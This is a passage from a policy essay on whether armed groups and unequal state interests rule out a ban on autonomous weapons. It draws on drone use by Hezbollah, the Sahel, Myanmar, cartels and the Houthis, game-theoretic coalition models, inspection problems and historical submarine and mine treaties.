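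Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones are the strongest evidence that an armed group can cause one of the world's best-equipped armies serious trouble without autonomy, since a cable connects each drone to its pilot. They killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers between March and late June 2026, a third of Israel's military deaths in Lebanon in that period (Diamond, 2026, *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat*). By mid-August Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*).

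Remote pilots fly the drones that Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe in the Sahel. JNIM has mostly used drones to drop explosives, but in 2026 it made more use of drones that crash into their targets. Its fighters also combine drones with ground attacks. In *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, Noude (2026) reports that fighters began an ambush near Niono in September with drones, then attacked the convoy and killed at least four Russians. The Reuters investigation describes a video in which a drone "locks on" to a Russian vehicle. The phrase might mean that the drone had terminal guidance, but it might also mean that the pilot aimed at the vehicle.

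Myanmar's resistance groups carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes between December 2021 and mid-2025, by ACLED's count, which treats several strikes on one place in one day as a single event. The army's use of jammers is good evidence that these drones relied on pilots, because jammers work by cutting the link between pilot and drone. Some groups have since moved to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. In October 2025 the Myanmar specialist Richard Horsey judged that the army had reduced the rebels' advantage without erasing it (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, 2025). By February 2026 the army was well ahead in one count, Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026), which attributes 40 recorded strikes to the army and 12 to resistance forces.

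ACLED also writes that the Myanmar army's kamikaze drones "hover, identify targets, and then launch their own attacks", which suggests autonomy, but it doesn't specify whether software or a pilot identifies the targets. If it was software, the autonomous weapons in this war belonged to the government.

Mexican cartels use commercial drones against rivals, police and civilians, according to *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Corpi's *Fiber-optic drones seized in Sinaloa raise concerns in Mexico* (October 2026) reports the seizure of fibre-optic drones, which can get past electronic defences. Rodríguez's *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (2026) mentions reports of cartel members among Ukraine's forces, where they could have learned to fly such drones. This evidence all points to piloted drones, though there is less detail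 about individual attacks than there is for Lebanon.

The Houthis are the hardest to classify. Their long-range drones generally fly to a location that somebody chose beforehand, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. But Iran has also supplied the Houthis with the 358, an anti-aircraft missile that reportedly circles an area until its sensors detect an aircraft. If nobody picks the aircraft, the 358 is an autonomous weapon, much like the Harpy. Little public evidence shows how Houthi crews use it, and its targets have mostly been American drones.

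In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic revealed that a weapons-engineering cell in Houthi-held territory in Yemen had used its Claude model for three advanced weapons programmes. *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, notes that Anthropic did not attribute the work directly to the Houthis. AGSI thinks the cell used the model to fill gaps in its technical expertise. The cell used AI to design weapons, not to select targets, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted the activity. The case still weakens one reason for thinking that armed groups could not develop autonomous weapons, which was that they had too few engineers.

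| Groups | Where the drones come from | Who picks the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Local assembly from civilian parts; Iran for other weapons | A pilot, for fibre-optic drones | Strong |
| JNIM and the FLA | Commercial drones, probably smuggled | A pilot | Good overall, thin for single attacks |
| Myanmar's resistance | Commercial drones and parts, many from China | A pilot | Strong, because jamming stops them |
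| Mexican cartels | Commercial drones | A pilot | Fair |
| Houthis | Iran, plus growing local production | A planner, for long-range drones; unclear for the 358 missile | Good for the drones, weak for the missile |

### Do armed groups ever keep to rules?

Opponents of a ban can argue that armed groups will never comply, so states must not accept one either. Landmines are a good test of that claim. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine kills without anyone choosing the particular victim, though it does not search for targets. Mines are also cheap and can guard ground in place of a sentry, so a group that gives them up loses something useful.

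Since 2000, the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has asked armed groups to sign "deeds of commitment", one-sided public promises. Signing does not change a group's legal status or make it legitimate, but the group agrees to let Geneva Call check on it, according to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*. By September 2017, 49 armed movements had promised not to use, produce, stockpile or sell anti-personnel mines, according to its *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention*. By then, 162 states had ratified the treaty banning the same weapons.

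Geneva Call checks compliance through the groups' own reports and visits to them. It has no power to punish a group, but the deed allows it to publicise violations (Geneva Call, 2023). In an early progress report, from about 2007, Geneva Call found that 29 of around 34 signatories had supplied information and helped with its visits. It found that 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban among their own fighters, such as orders, training or discipline.

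Some groups went beyond reporting and gave up their mines. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, finished destroying its stockpile of 20,493 mines in January 2019 (Geneva Call). The Sudan People's Liberation Movement renounced mines in 2001, while it was still a rebel force. Its leaders later governed South Sudan, which joined the mine ban treaty within months of independence in 2011 (Geneva Call, *South Sudan*). A group that accepts a rule as a rebel force may therefore keep it once in government.

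Geneva Call says the signatories have "mainly respected their commitments". Bongard and Somer (2011) reach a similar conclusion in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, and find that the monitoring in ordinary treaties rarely covers armed groups and is weak when it does. Both worked for Geneva Call, however, so most of this evidence comes from the organisation that runs the scheme.

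The groups that signed also selected themselves. By January 2019 Geneva Call had approached or worked with more than 120 armed groups, and just over 60 had signed a deed on any subject. Those that sign probably care more than most about international recognition, or about civilians who have to walk through the minefields. Islamic State's affiliates and the Mexican cartels seem much less likely to sign. The Houthis want to be treated as a state, yet they have laid mines on a very large scale. The record shows that some armed groups comply, but not that the most dangerous ones would.

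A promise about autonomy would also be harder to check. Mines and stockpiles are physical objects that inspectors can look for, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A group could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval before attacking, then change the program after they leave.

### Duties that need no signature

Armed groups have legal duties in war, whether or not they have signed anything. Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions applies to "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war and forbids, for example, murdering prisoners. Customary law adds the duty to distinguish between fighters and civilians, which applies whether a group attacks with a rifle or an autonomous drone.

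A new protocol on autonomous weapons could bind armed groups without their consent, as the rules of the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks take place, already can. In 2001 the parties to the CCW extended its rules to civil wars. In a state that has accepted the change, the rules bind every party to the conflict, including the rebels.

Enforcement against armed groups is weak. The International Criminal Court has convicted only two members of Ansar Dine, a Malian group that later became part of JNIM, for crimes in Timbuktu. Rebels also have little legal incentive to obey the laws of war, because their government can usually prosecute them for taking up arms even if they do. Humanitarian law applies to the cartels only if they are organised enough, and the fighting intense enough, to count as an armed conflict; otherwise they are subject to criminal law, which they already ignore.

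### Should states keep their hands free?

States could have reason to accept a treaty even if no armed group complied with it. That depends on whether autonomous weapons of their own would protect them. Israel has responded to Hezbollah's drones with netting and shotguns, and companies are developing better sensors. A ban would affect none of these. Israel might also want guns that shoot down drones automatically, since a soldier may have only seconds to react. Banning such guns would put Israel at a disadvantage, but a treaty could allow weapons that fire only at incoming drones and missiles.

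States have faced this choice before. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and Islamic State later used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. Governments did not conclude that they needed chemical weapons too, because such weapons would have been useless against either group. Autonomous weapons could be more useful. A state with few soldiers, for example, might use them to guard a long border against infiltrators. But it would want them because it lacked soldiers, whether or not the infiltrators had autonomous weapons too.

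Armed groups can reduce the value of a treaty between states. In the earlier example, each of two states got 6 points from mutual restraint and 3 from mutual arming, so a treaty was worth 3 points to each. Suppose that an armed group gets autonomous weapons whatever the states do, and that this lowers a state's payoff by 2 points if the state has no such weapons and by 1 point if it has them. Mutual restraint now yields 4 points and mutual arming 2, so the treaty is worth only 2 points to each state.

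The group reduces the treaty's value by the amount of protection that a state's own autonomous weapons would provide against it, here 1 point. If the weapons provided no protection, each state would lose 2 points to the group with or without the treaty, and the treaty would still be worth 3. If they provided more than 3 points of protection, the states would be in deadlock and would no longer want the treaty.

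Armed groups could also make a treaty more valuable. They capture, buy and copy what armies use, as the spread of drone tactics from Ukraine shows. If a group could get autonomous weapons only when states built them, mutual restraint would still yield 6 and mutual arming would yield 2, so the treaty would be worth 4. Whether armed groups raise the treaty's value therefore depends on where they would get the technology. Russell's warning about freely available software suggests that a treaty between states would not keep the technology from them, whereas a missile like the 358 comes from a state's arms industry.

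### Denying supply

Rival states that refuse to give up a weapon themselves may still agree to keep it from armed groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which let the Council's five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons. The resolution forbids every state to support non-state actors that seek such weapons, and requires every state to outlaw those actors' efforts, secure the relevant materials and control their export. Because these duties fall on states, the resolution doesn't need any armed group's consent to work.

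Resolution 1540 covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction, so covering autonomous weapons with ordinary explosives would require a new resolution. These weapons would also be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because few places hold plutonium, while shops around the world sell drones and border guards cannot stop people from sending software abroad.

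Myanmar's experience suggests that even imperfect controls on drone parts can hurt armed groups. In September 2024 the military government asked China to block drone parts from reaching the resistance, and it reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold them in Myanmar. ACLED reports that the agricultural drones the groups use in combat cost about $3,000 in 2023 and $6,250 by 2025, though inflation and a falling currency explain part of the increase. The resistance's drone strikes have also declined, partly because of jamming. China's position was unusual, because it makes most of the parts and shares a border with the groups that want them.

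Such controls are most promising against groups that arm themselves, like the cartels, because few governments want them to have better weapons. They are less promising when a state arms the group, because that state wants the supply to continue. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in 2015, yet investigators still find Iranian support behind their missiles and drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*. AlTaher (2026), in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, quotes experts who call the new equipment a "direct threat" to shipping.

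The two kinds of group overlap. After the fall of the Assad government cut its supply line through Syria, Hezbollah turned to drones that it apparently makes itself from civilian parts. UN experts found that the Houthis' local production from commercial components is also growing, according to *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), an article from وكالة خبر للأنباء, a Yemeni news agency hostile to the group. Cutting off a group's sponsor may therefore delay the group more than disarm it. The delay could be longer for autonomous weapons than for simple drones if groups cannot find reliable software elsewhere.

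Other states can bargain with a state that sponsors an armed group. Iran, for example, could keep arming the Houthis but withhold weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty could ban transfers of these weapons to armed groups even if it let states keep them. Iran would have some reason to agree, because its enemies could supply the Kurdish and Baluch armed groups it faces.

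## Does unequal gain make universal restraint unreachable?

An agreement among many states can fail in ways that one between two states cannot. Some states can hold back while the rest arm, a state can benefit from a treaty it never joined, and one departure may lead to others. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory of such agreements to study pollution and trade, but it applies to weapons too. It suggests that unequal gain alone doesn't rule out universal restraint. The serious difficulty starts when a state gains more by arming than all the others together lose by it. But even states with identical payoffs would struggle to keep everyone in the agreement.

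### A model with ten states

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied either-or choices in which each person's decision affects everyone else. Hockey players at the time went without helmets, partly from vanity and partly because they thought helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Joining a treaty is a similar choice, because a state can only join or stay out once diplomats have settled the text.

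Suppose that ten states each decide whether to arm with autonomous weapons. When a state arms, each of the other nine loses 1 point. Seven low-gain states would each gain 3 points by arming, after their own costs. Three high-gain states, which might be short of soldiers or face a stronger enemy, would each gain 12. As before, the numbers are invented.

If nobody arms, every state gets 0. If all ten arm, each suffers 9 points of harm from the others, so a low-gain state ends up with -6 and a high-gain state with 3. The high-gain states are therefore in deadlock, since they prefer an arms race to universal restraint. The low-gain states would much rather that nobody armed, but each is still 3 points better off if it arms, whatever the others do, so without an agreement all ten arm.

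*The logic of collective action*, Wikisum's summary of Mancur Olson's 1965 book, explains when groups overcome this kind of problem. In a "privileged" group, one member values the common benefit enough to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, the others notice when a member fails to contribute, while in a "latent" group they don't. The ten states are not a privileged group, because a state that holds back alone gives up its own gain and gets nothing in return. But ten is few enough for each state to notice what the others do. If there were 200 states, one more with autonomous weapons might make little difference to anybody.

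### The smallest worthwhile coalition

Some of the low-gain states could agree to hold back even if everyone else armed. The table shows what each state would get.

| Low-gain states that hold back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each low-gain state that arms | Payoff to each high-gain state, which arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | -6 | 3 |
| 4 | -6 | -2 | 7 |
| 5 | -5 | -1 | 8 |
| 6 | -4 | 0 | 9 |
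| 7 | -3 | – | 10 |

A member of the agreement gives up 3 points, and each other member spares it 1 point of harm. It breaks even with three other members and comes out 1 point ahead with four. Five is therefore the smallest number of states that do better by holding back together, even if all others arm. Schelling calls this number k.

States outside the agreement benefit most. When five low-gain states hold back, each of them gains 1 point compared with an arms race, while each of the five outsiders gains 5. When all seven low-gain states hold back, they gain 3 points each, and the high-gain states gain 7 each without giving up anything. Schelling remarks that members of such a coalition may resent the free riders and still be right to join.

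In this model, it takes five low-gain states to make restraint worthwhile, however many others arm. Schelling compares two cases from whaling. If whalers want a lighthouse, a few of them can share its cost and gain more than they pay, no matter how many others use the light. But if they want to preserve the whales, their restraint is useless once enough outsiders hunt without limit. Autonomous weapons could resemble either case. A small group can benefit from its members' restraint if each state's weapons threaten the others separately, but not if two or three exporters are enough to supply everyone.

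### Why five states can hold together and seven cannot

Suppose that all seven low-gain states have agreed to hold back, and one of them leaves. It goes from -3 to 0, while the other six drop from -3 to -4. Those six would get -6 if they gave up the agreement and armed, so they prefer to stay, and the state that left goes unpunished. Every member can see this, so each has a reason to be the one that leaves.

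An agreement with five members holds because it is only just worth having. If one member leaves, the remaining four get -6 whether they hold back or arm, so they lose nothing by dissolving the agreement. A member that expects them to dissolve it stays, because it gets -5 by staying and -6 by leaving. If it expected the others to carry on without it, it would leave, because leaving would then give it -2.

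Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves a general version of this result for identical states. The stable agreement has just enough members to be worthwhile. In the terms used here, that is the smallest whole number greater than 1 plus a state's own gain. The agreement needs five members if each state gains 3, ten if each gains 8, and fourteen if each gains 12, which is more states than the model contains.

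Universal restraint is easiest to sustain when it achieves least. If all ten states gained 8 by arming, an agreement among all ten could hold, but it would be worth only 1 point to each. If all ten gained 3, universal restraint would be worth 6 points to each, but only five would stay. High-gain states therefore cannot fully explain why universal restraint fails, since it would also fail among ten states that each gained 3 and had no means of enforcement. The shortfall is greater in larger groups. If 200 states each gained 3, an arms race would leave every state at -196, and the stable agreement would still have only five members, leaving each of them 1 point better off and every other state 5 points better off. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many states are involved.

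Repeated dealings do less to solve the problem among seven states than between two. All seven could announce that if any of them ever arms, they will all arm permanently. That threat would deter a patient state that believed it. But if one state did arm, the other six would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat, and they could agree not to. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) describes the underlying idea as the view that players will not carry out a punishment that hurts all of them.

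Barrett also considers a milder punishment, in which the state that armed has to hold back for a while as the others arm. With seven members, each of the six punishers would get -5 during that period, but -3 if they forgave the offender at once. With five members, the punishers would get -5 either way, so they could carry out the threat. Repetition therefore again produces an agreement of five. Theory can't exclude a larger agreement that survives because everyone believes one departure would destroy it, but members would have to keep believing this even though ending the agreement after a departure would not be in their interest.

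Barrett distinguishes leaving a treaty from cheating on it. A member that cheats does no more harm than one that leaves and arms openly, so a group that can deter departures can also deter any cheating it can detect. International law forbids only the cheating, because states generally accept a duty to obey the treaties they have joined but have no duty to join one.

### Could the others pay the high-gain states to join?

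Once the seven low-gain states hold back, each of the three high-gain states gets 10 points by arming and would get 0 by joining them. Bringing in all three would therefore take 30 points in compensation. Universal restraint would raise each low-gain state from -3 to 0, a total gain of 21 points. Even if the seven handed over all of it, they would be 9 points short.

Better bargaining could not close this gap, because the ten states as a group are worse off under universal restraint. When one state arms, the other nine lose 9 points in total. In principle, they can pay it to hold back if it would gain less than 9 points from arming, but not if it would gain more. The high-gain states are each 3 points above this threshold, which is why the payment falls 9 points short.

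If the high-gain states gained 8 instead of 12, all ten states would prefer universal restraint to an arms race, since even a high-gain state would get -1 from an arms race and 0 from restraint. If the seven were already holding back, the other three would need 18 points in compensation to join them, 6 each, which the seven could provide from the 21 points they would gain. Gains of 8 and 3 are still very unequal, so whether universal restraint is reachable depends more on the size of the largest gains than on the inequality.

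A treaty that is attractive to every state can still be unstable, because a high-gain state could leave and go from 0 to 8 points. The low-gain states would then get -1, and they would have no reason to start an arms race that would give them -6. The treaty would therefore need a penalty of more than 8 points for leaving.

The seven low-gain states also weaken their bargaining position if they hold back first. A high-gain state that expects an arms race if talks fail would join a treaty without compensation, because it would get 0 instead of -1. If it expects the seven to hold back regardless, it can get 6 by staying out and will want compensation to join. Schelling points out that a coalition can be "too large" because it leaves outsiders with no reason to join. The seven could threaten to arm unless the others joined, but the others might reasonably doubt the threat.

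The threshold is the same for every state only because each armed state harms every other state equally. Suppose that one low-gain state is so exposed that each armed state harms it by 5 points instead of 1. Each high-gain state that arms then does 13 points of harm to the others, more than the 12 it gains. Nothing has changed for the high-gain states themselves, so they are still in deadlock, but universal restraint would now be worth 33 points to the seven low-gain states, more than the 30 needed to compensate the high-gain states. The exposed state would have to provide at least 12 of those 30 points from the 15 it would gain. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about agreements on public goods in general, finding that differences between states can be an asset instead of an obstacle.

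Payments also require trust. *Side Payments in World Politics* stresses that they work only if the parties can make binding agreements. A state that gives up a weapon in return for ten years of aid has to believe that the aid will continue, and the donor that the state won't reacquire the weapon when the aid ends.

A treaty covering fewer weapons could also bring some states below the threshold. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London treat both an agreement's membership and how much it demands as choices that states make. Suppose that one class of autonomous weapons accounts for 4 of a high-gain state's 12 points but for half the harm the state does to others, or 4.5 points. Banning only that class would bring the state below the threshold, even though a complete ban would not. Universal restraint might then be possible for some autonomous weapons but not for the rest.

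### Is any real state above the threshold?

No one can measure these payoffs, but the source of a state's gain gives some indication of them. When a state gains only relative strength, its rival loses about as much, and any harm to third parties adds to that loss, so the total harm is greater than the gain. Such a state could be above the threshold only if it cared much more than its rival about what was at stake, which is plausible when one is fighting for survival and the other for a province.

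Autonomous weapons can also benefit a state without taking anything from others, for example by saving its soldiers' lives or time. Such gains could put a state above the threshold most easily, but machines that a treaty would still allow already provide much of them. A shortage of soldiers is therefore probably a weaker reason to expect deadlock than these states' enthusiasm for drones suggests, though the reason is stronger when a state fears conquest and has too few people to operate its weapons.

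Coe and Vaynman (2019) are more optimistic about the payoffs in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model of two states, arming is expensive and brings only bargaining power, so the rivals could agree on the settlement an arms race would have produced and save the cost of the race. If inspections were harmless to the state being inspected, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The apparent conflict with the deadlock model comes from different assumptions. Coe and Vaynman let states trade concessions freely and leave out gains like a soldier's life saved. Their result is good evidence that fear of a stronger rival need not prevent a treaty, but it has less bearing on a state that wants the weapons to save its own people.

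### Enforcement and inspection

Penalties might hold a treaty together where payments cannot. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each side would punish a violation for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

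Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states usually obey their treaties and concluded that enforcement mattered little. They compare this reasoning to praising a school orchestra for making few mistakes without asking how difficult the music was. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%, so obeying it did not require much restraint.

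The agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic nuclear weapons fit the argument less well, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be less impressive than they look, because they are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer exists. That is reasonable for the later agreements but less convincing for the missile treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

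To deter a violation, a penalty has to exceed what the violator gains, regardless of the harm to others. In the ten-state model, the penalty must be more than 3 points for a low-gain state and more than 12 for a high-gain one. A penalty just large enough to deter most members would be too small to deter the three most likely to leave, and those three would not join a treaty with a penalty large enough to deter them. They might join a treaty that required little change from them. Ukraine, for example, would probably obey a treaty that required only what its defence ministry already demands, but its compliance would be weak evidence of how it would behave under a more demanding one.

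Members also have to find out about a violation before they can punish it. Coe and Vaynman think this is where most arms control fails. An inspector who sees enough to be sure a state isn't cheating may also learn where its forces are weak. They find that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though by 1996 it had no prohibited weapons left to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The three settings Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though a few very large rivalries make up most of that share.

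Autonomous weapons look like a hard case for inspectors. Inspections are likely to be most intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian equipment, and an autonomous drone can be all of these. To check that a drone waits for a person's approval, inspectors might have to read its code, which could also show them how it recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. A frontline state would have good reason to refuse such an inspection, even if it were complying with the agreement.

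The ten-state model includes none of this because it assumes that every state can see who has armed, which rules out hidden violations. It also leaves out accidents, which could hurt others and reduce a state's own gain from arming. It has no armed groups, which might acquire the weapons whatever the ten states did, and no allies, who could protect a state that held back. Each state chooses only once, whereas in Fearon's model states accumulate weapons over time, and a race between unequal rivals can end in war or peace.

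### When states fear only their rivals

The model also assumes that every state fears every other equally, but a new weapon in Pakistan matters a great deal to India and hardly at all to Brazil. In the ten-state model, a departure from the agreement takes 1 point from each remaining state but gives none of them a new reason to arm, because arming is worth the same whatever the others do. Between rivals, however, one side's weapons can give the other a reason to arm, so one departure can lead to another. Schelling describes a person who would want to carry a gun only if everyone else did, and asks whether nuclear weapons are similar.

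An example with lamps shows how far the effect can spread. Each person in a row has a 60-watt bulb, needs 100 watts to read, and gets half as much light from a neighbour's bulb as from their own. Anyone with two lit neighbours has 120 watts and can read. The people at the ends have only one neighbour, so they get 90 watts and switch off. That leaves the next two people with 90 watts, so they switch off too, and so on until the whole row is dark. In a circle, everyone would have two neighbours, so every lamp could stay on.

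Suppose that a state loses 2 points by arming itself with autonomous weapons. It also loses points to an armed rival: 5 if it has no autonomous weapons, and 2 if it has them. With no armed rival, the state prefers to hold back, because it gets 0 instead of -2. With one armed rival, it gets -5 by holding back and -4 by arming, so it arms.

Suppose South Korea stays outside a treaty because it is short of soldiers. North Korea arms in response, and Japan leaves the treaty because North Korea has armed. China then leaves because of Japan, India because of China, and Pakistan because of India, even though Pakistan has no quarrel with South Korea. All five countries that followed South Korea would have kept to the treaty if their own rivals had, and each is 4 to 6 points worse off than under universal restraint.

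This chain is an illustration, not a forecast. Real rivalries form a web, and China would worry much more about American weapons than Japanese ones. If the United States were the holdout, the effect would reach China and Russia directly, then spread to the states that fear them. Which states hold out can therefore matter more than how many do. A treaty joined by 150 states with no serious rivals might do almost nothing to prevent an arms race among the rest.

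A chain can also stop if one state in it has less to lose by staying unarmed. If an ally's protection or good air defences reduced the harm to an unarmed Japan from 5 points to 3, Japan would get -3 by holding back and -4 by arming, so it would stay in the treaty. China, India and Pakistan would then stay too. Protecting one well-placed state could keep three others in, and might be much cheaper than paying South Korea to join.

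Once all six states have armed, the chain is hard to reverse. Even if South Korea disarmed, North Korea would still face an armed Japan and would keep its weapons. If only some of the six disarmed, at least one of them would still have an armed rival and would want to rearm. The economists Heal and Kunreuther show that when choices reinforce one another, it is sometimes possible to tip everyone from a bad outcome to a better one, but in this example all six states would have to disarm together, even though they armed one at a time.

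On the battlefield, autonomous weapons mainly endanger a state's rivals, but their spread to armed groups could hurt almost anyone, so an account of only one of these harms is incomplete. If one state abandons restraint, its rivals, and then their rivals, are more likely to follow where the battlefield danger outweighs the danger from armed groups, as it probably does for frontline states.

### Could stigma change the payoffs?

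The argument so far assumes that a treaty changes what states do but not what they want. Constructivists, who hold that shared norms help to shape states' interests, would object. If enough states renounce a weapon, using it can mark a government as cruel or lawless, and even a state that never signed may become reluctant to use it. Schelling allowed for a similar effect when he wrote that a coalition "can change payoffs by its mere existence". For example, a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but nobody thought a baseball player timid for wearing one that his league required.

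The effect could be large enough to overturn the earlier results. Suppose that each state that holds back reduces the gain of every armed state by 0.6 points, through criticism, lost trade or the disapproval of its own citizens. A state that left the coalition of seven would gain 3 points by arming but lose 3.6 because the other six held back. It would therefore stay, and the previously unstable coalition would be stable. Each of the three high-gain states would get 5.8 points instead of 10 if only those three armed. Bringing them in would take 17.4 points, which the seven could cover from their 21.

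If the stigma were 0.4 points instead, a state leaving the seven would lose only 2.4 points to disapproval and would still come out ahead. Bringing in the high-gain states would also require 21.6 points, slightly more than the seven would gain. The constructivists' objection is therefore right in principle, but how much it matters depends on how strong the stigma is.

Sceptics reply that stigma has the least effect on the states with the strongest reasons to use these weapons. A government that fears conquest will accept a great deal of criticism, and its allies may think its conduct justified. Brecher and colleagues cite the naval treaties of the 1930s, which restricted submarine warfare until the United States and Germany each ignored them when it was useful to do so.

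The reply is stronger for great powers than for small ones. A frontline state often depends on other countries for arms and money, and voters in those countries may object to weapons that choose whom to kill. Ukraine would find it harder than Russia to ignore German disapproval. The stigma created by a treaty could therefore restrain the weaker side of a rivalry more than the stronger, which would give the weaker side another reason to oppose the treaty.

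People must also know what happened before they can disapprove of it. A landmine is recognisable when someone digs it up, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person chose its last target. Creutz met silence from states and manufacturers about fully autonomous attacks, which suggests that they already expect some disapproval and can avoid it for now by saying nothing.

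## What did weaker states do about earlier weapons bans?

Governments have often tried to ban weapons that some of them badly wanted, and their behavior is better evidence than invented payoffs. If dependence on a weapon makes a state resist a ban, the states that most needed submarines, landmines, poison gas or nuclear weapons should have refused to join, or left once they felt threatened. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical review from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives some reason to expect this. It reports that Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars who studied past agreements, agreed that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether arms control succeeds.

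However, a state that refuses a ban may be in deadlock, meaning it would reject the ban even if its rivals obeyed it, or it may refuse only because a rival stays outside the ban or might cheat.

Blinding lasers are a useful baseline because hardly any army depended on them. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the ban. CNAS points out that armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have a similar effect in battle, so no state needed compensation. The ban is therefore weak evidence about a weapon that many armies want, although campaigners often cite it as a precedent for autonomous weapons because states agreed to it in advance and in the forum where autonomous weapons are now discussed.

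### Submarines

German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, often without warning, and many people afterwards wanted to outlaw submarines. According to *The Submarine and The Washington Conference of 1921* (Douglas, 1974), navies' interest in their practical uses had almost entirely overcome that feeling within three years. Britain, which depended on imports by sea, still wanted abolition. When five naval powers met in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922, Britain offered to scrap its whole submarine fleet, the largest in the world at about 80,000 tons, if the others did the same.

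France, Italy and Japan refused to ban submarines. The Washington conference had fixed battleship strengths for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, which left France with a third of Britain's tonnage. The French delegate Albert Sarraut called the submarine an excellent defensive weapon for countries without many battleships, and Japan's delegate said it was cheap and effective for an island nation. France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines, nearly three times what it had and as much as the original American plan allowed Britain.

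By the share rule described earlier, France had good reason to refuse Britain's offer to abolish submarines. It would have one ton of battleships for every three of Britain's but could have as many submarines, so its relative strength would rise if both countries built them. France refused even though Britain would have given up its submarines too, which makes this the clearest historical example of deadlock. Britain offered nothing else in return. France had already accepted a low battleship ratio, and Douglas thinks it did so partly to support its later claim to submarines.

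The United States, though Britain's equal at sea, also opposed a ban on submarines because it wanted them to defend its Pacific islands against Japan. The ban would therefore have failed even if France had agreed to it.

The American chairman proposed a compromise that would have frozen the French submarine fleet at about 31,000 tons. When France rejected it, Britain refused to limit the smaller warships it would need to hunt submarines, so the conference set no limit on the number of those warships.

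The delegates did agree on a treaty barring submarines from attacking merchant ships, but France never ratified it and it never took effect. Britain still preferred abolishing submarines at the Geneva naval talks of 1927, according to *Undersea Craft*, a wire report whose headline called them "useful to small powers".

Less demanding terms attracted more states. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave Japan the same submarine limit as Britain and the United States, 52,700 tons each, but allowed it fewer large cruisers. It also required a submarine's crew to get the people on a merchant ship to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. This rule let governments keep their submarines, which made it easy to accept in peacetime. France and Italy did not accept the tonnage limits, but they and Germany accepted the rule on merchant ships when a protocol restated it in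 1936, and more than 40 states had joined by 1939.

The rule failed in the Second World War. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Germany dropped its restrictions step by step from 1939. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it more dangerous for submarines to approach on the surface. The United States, which had proposed the 1922 rules, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol but did not base his sentence on it, partly because the Americans had fought the same way in the Pacific.

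Strong and weak navies therefore both broke the rule, and the weaker ones did not necessarily gain from keeping their submarines. Japan had defended submarines as a weapon suited to an island nation, yet American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost in the war. A state can be in deadlock because it wrongly expects to gain from a weapon.

A requirement for human control over autonomous weapons could resemble the requirement that submarines surface, because armies could keep the weapon but would lose some of its effectiveness. A submarine lost most of its advantage by surfacing, but a drone with terminal guidance keeps most of its advantage even when a person picks the target. A human-control rule should therefore survive better in war, except where jamming or the speed of an attack makes human approval as impractical as surfacing was.

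### Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions

Mines are most useful to defenders. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, explains that they slow attackers and steer them into areas that artillery and drones can cover. Russian minefields helped defeat Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

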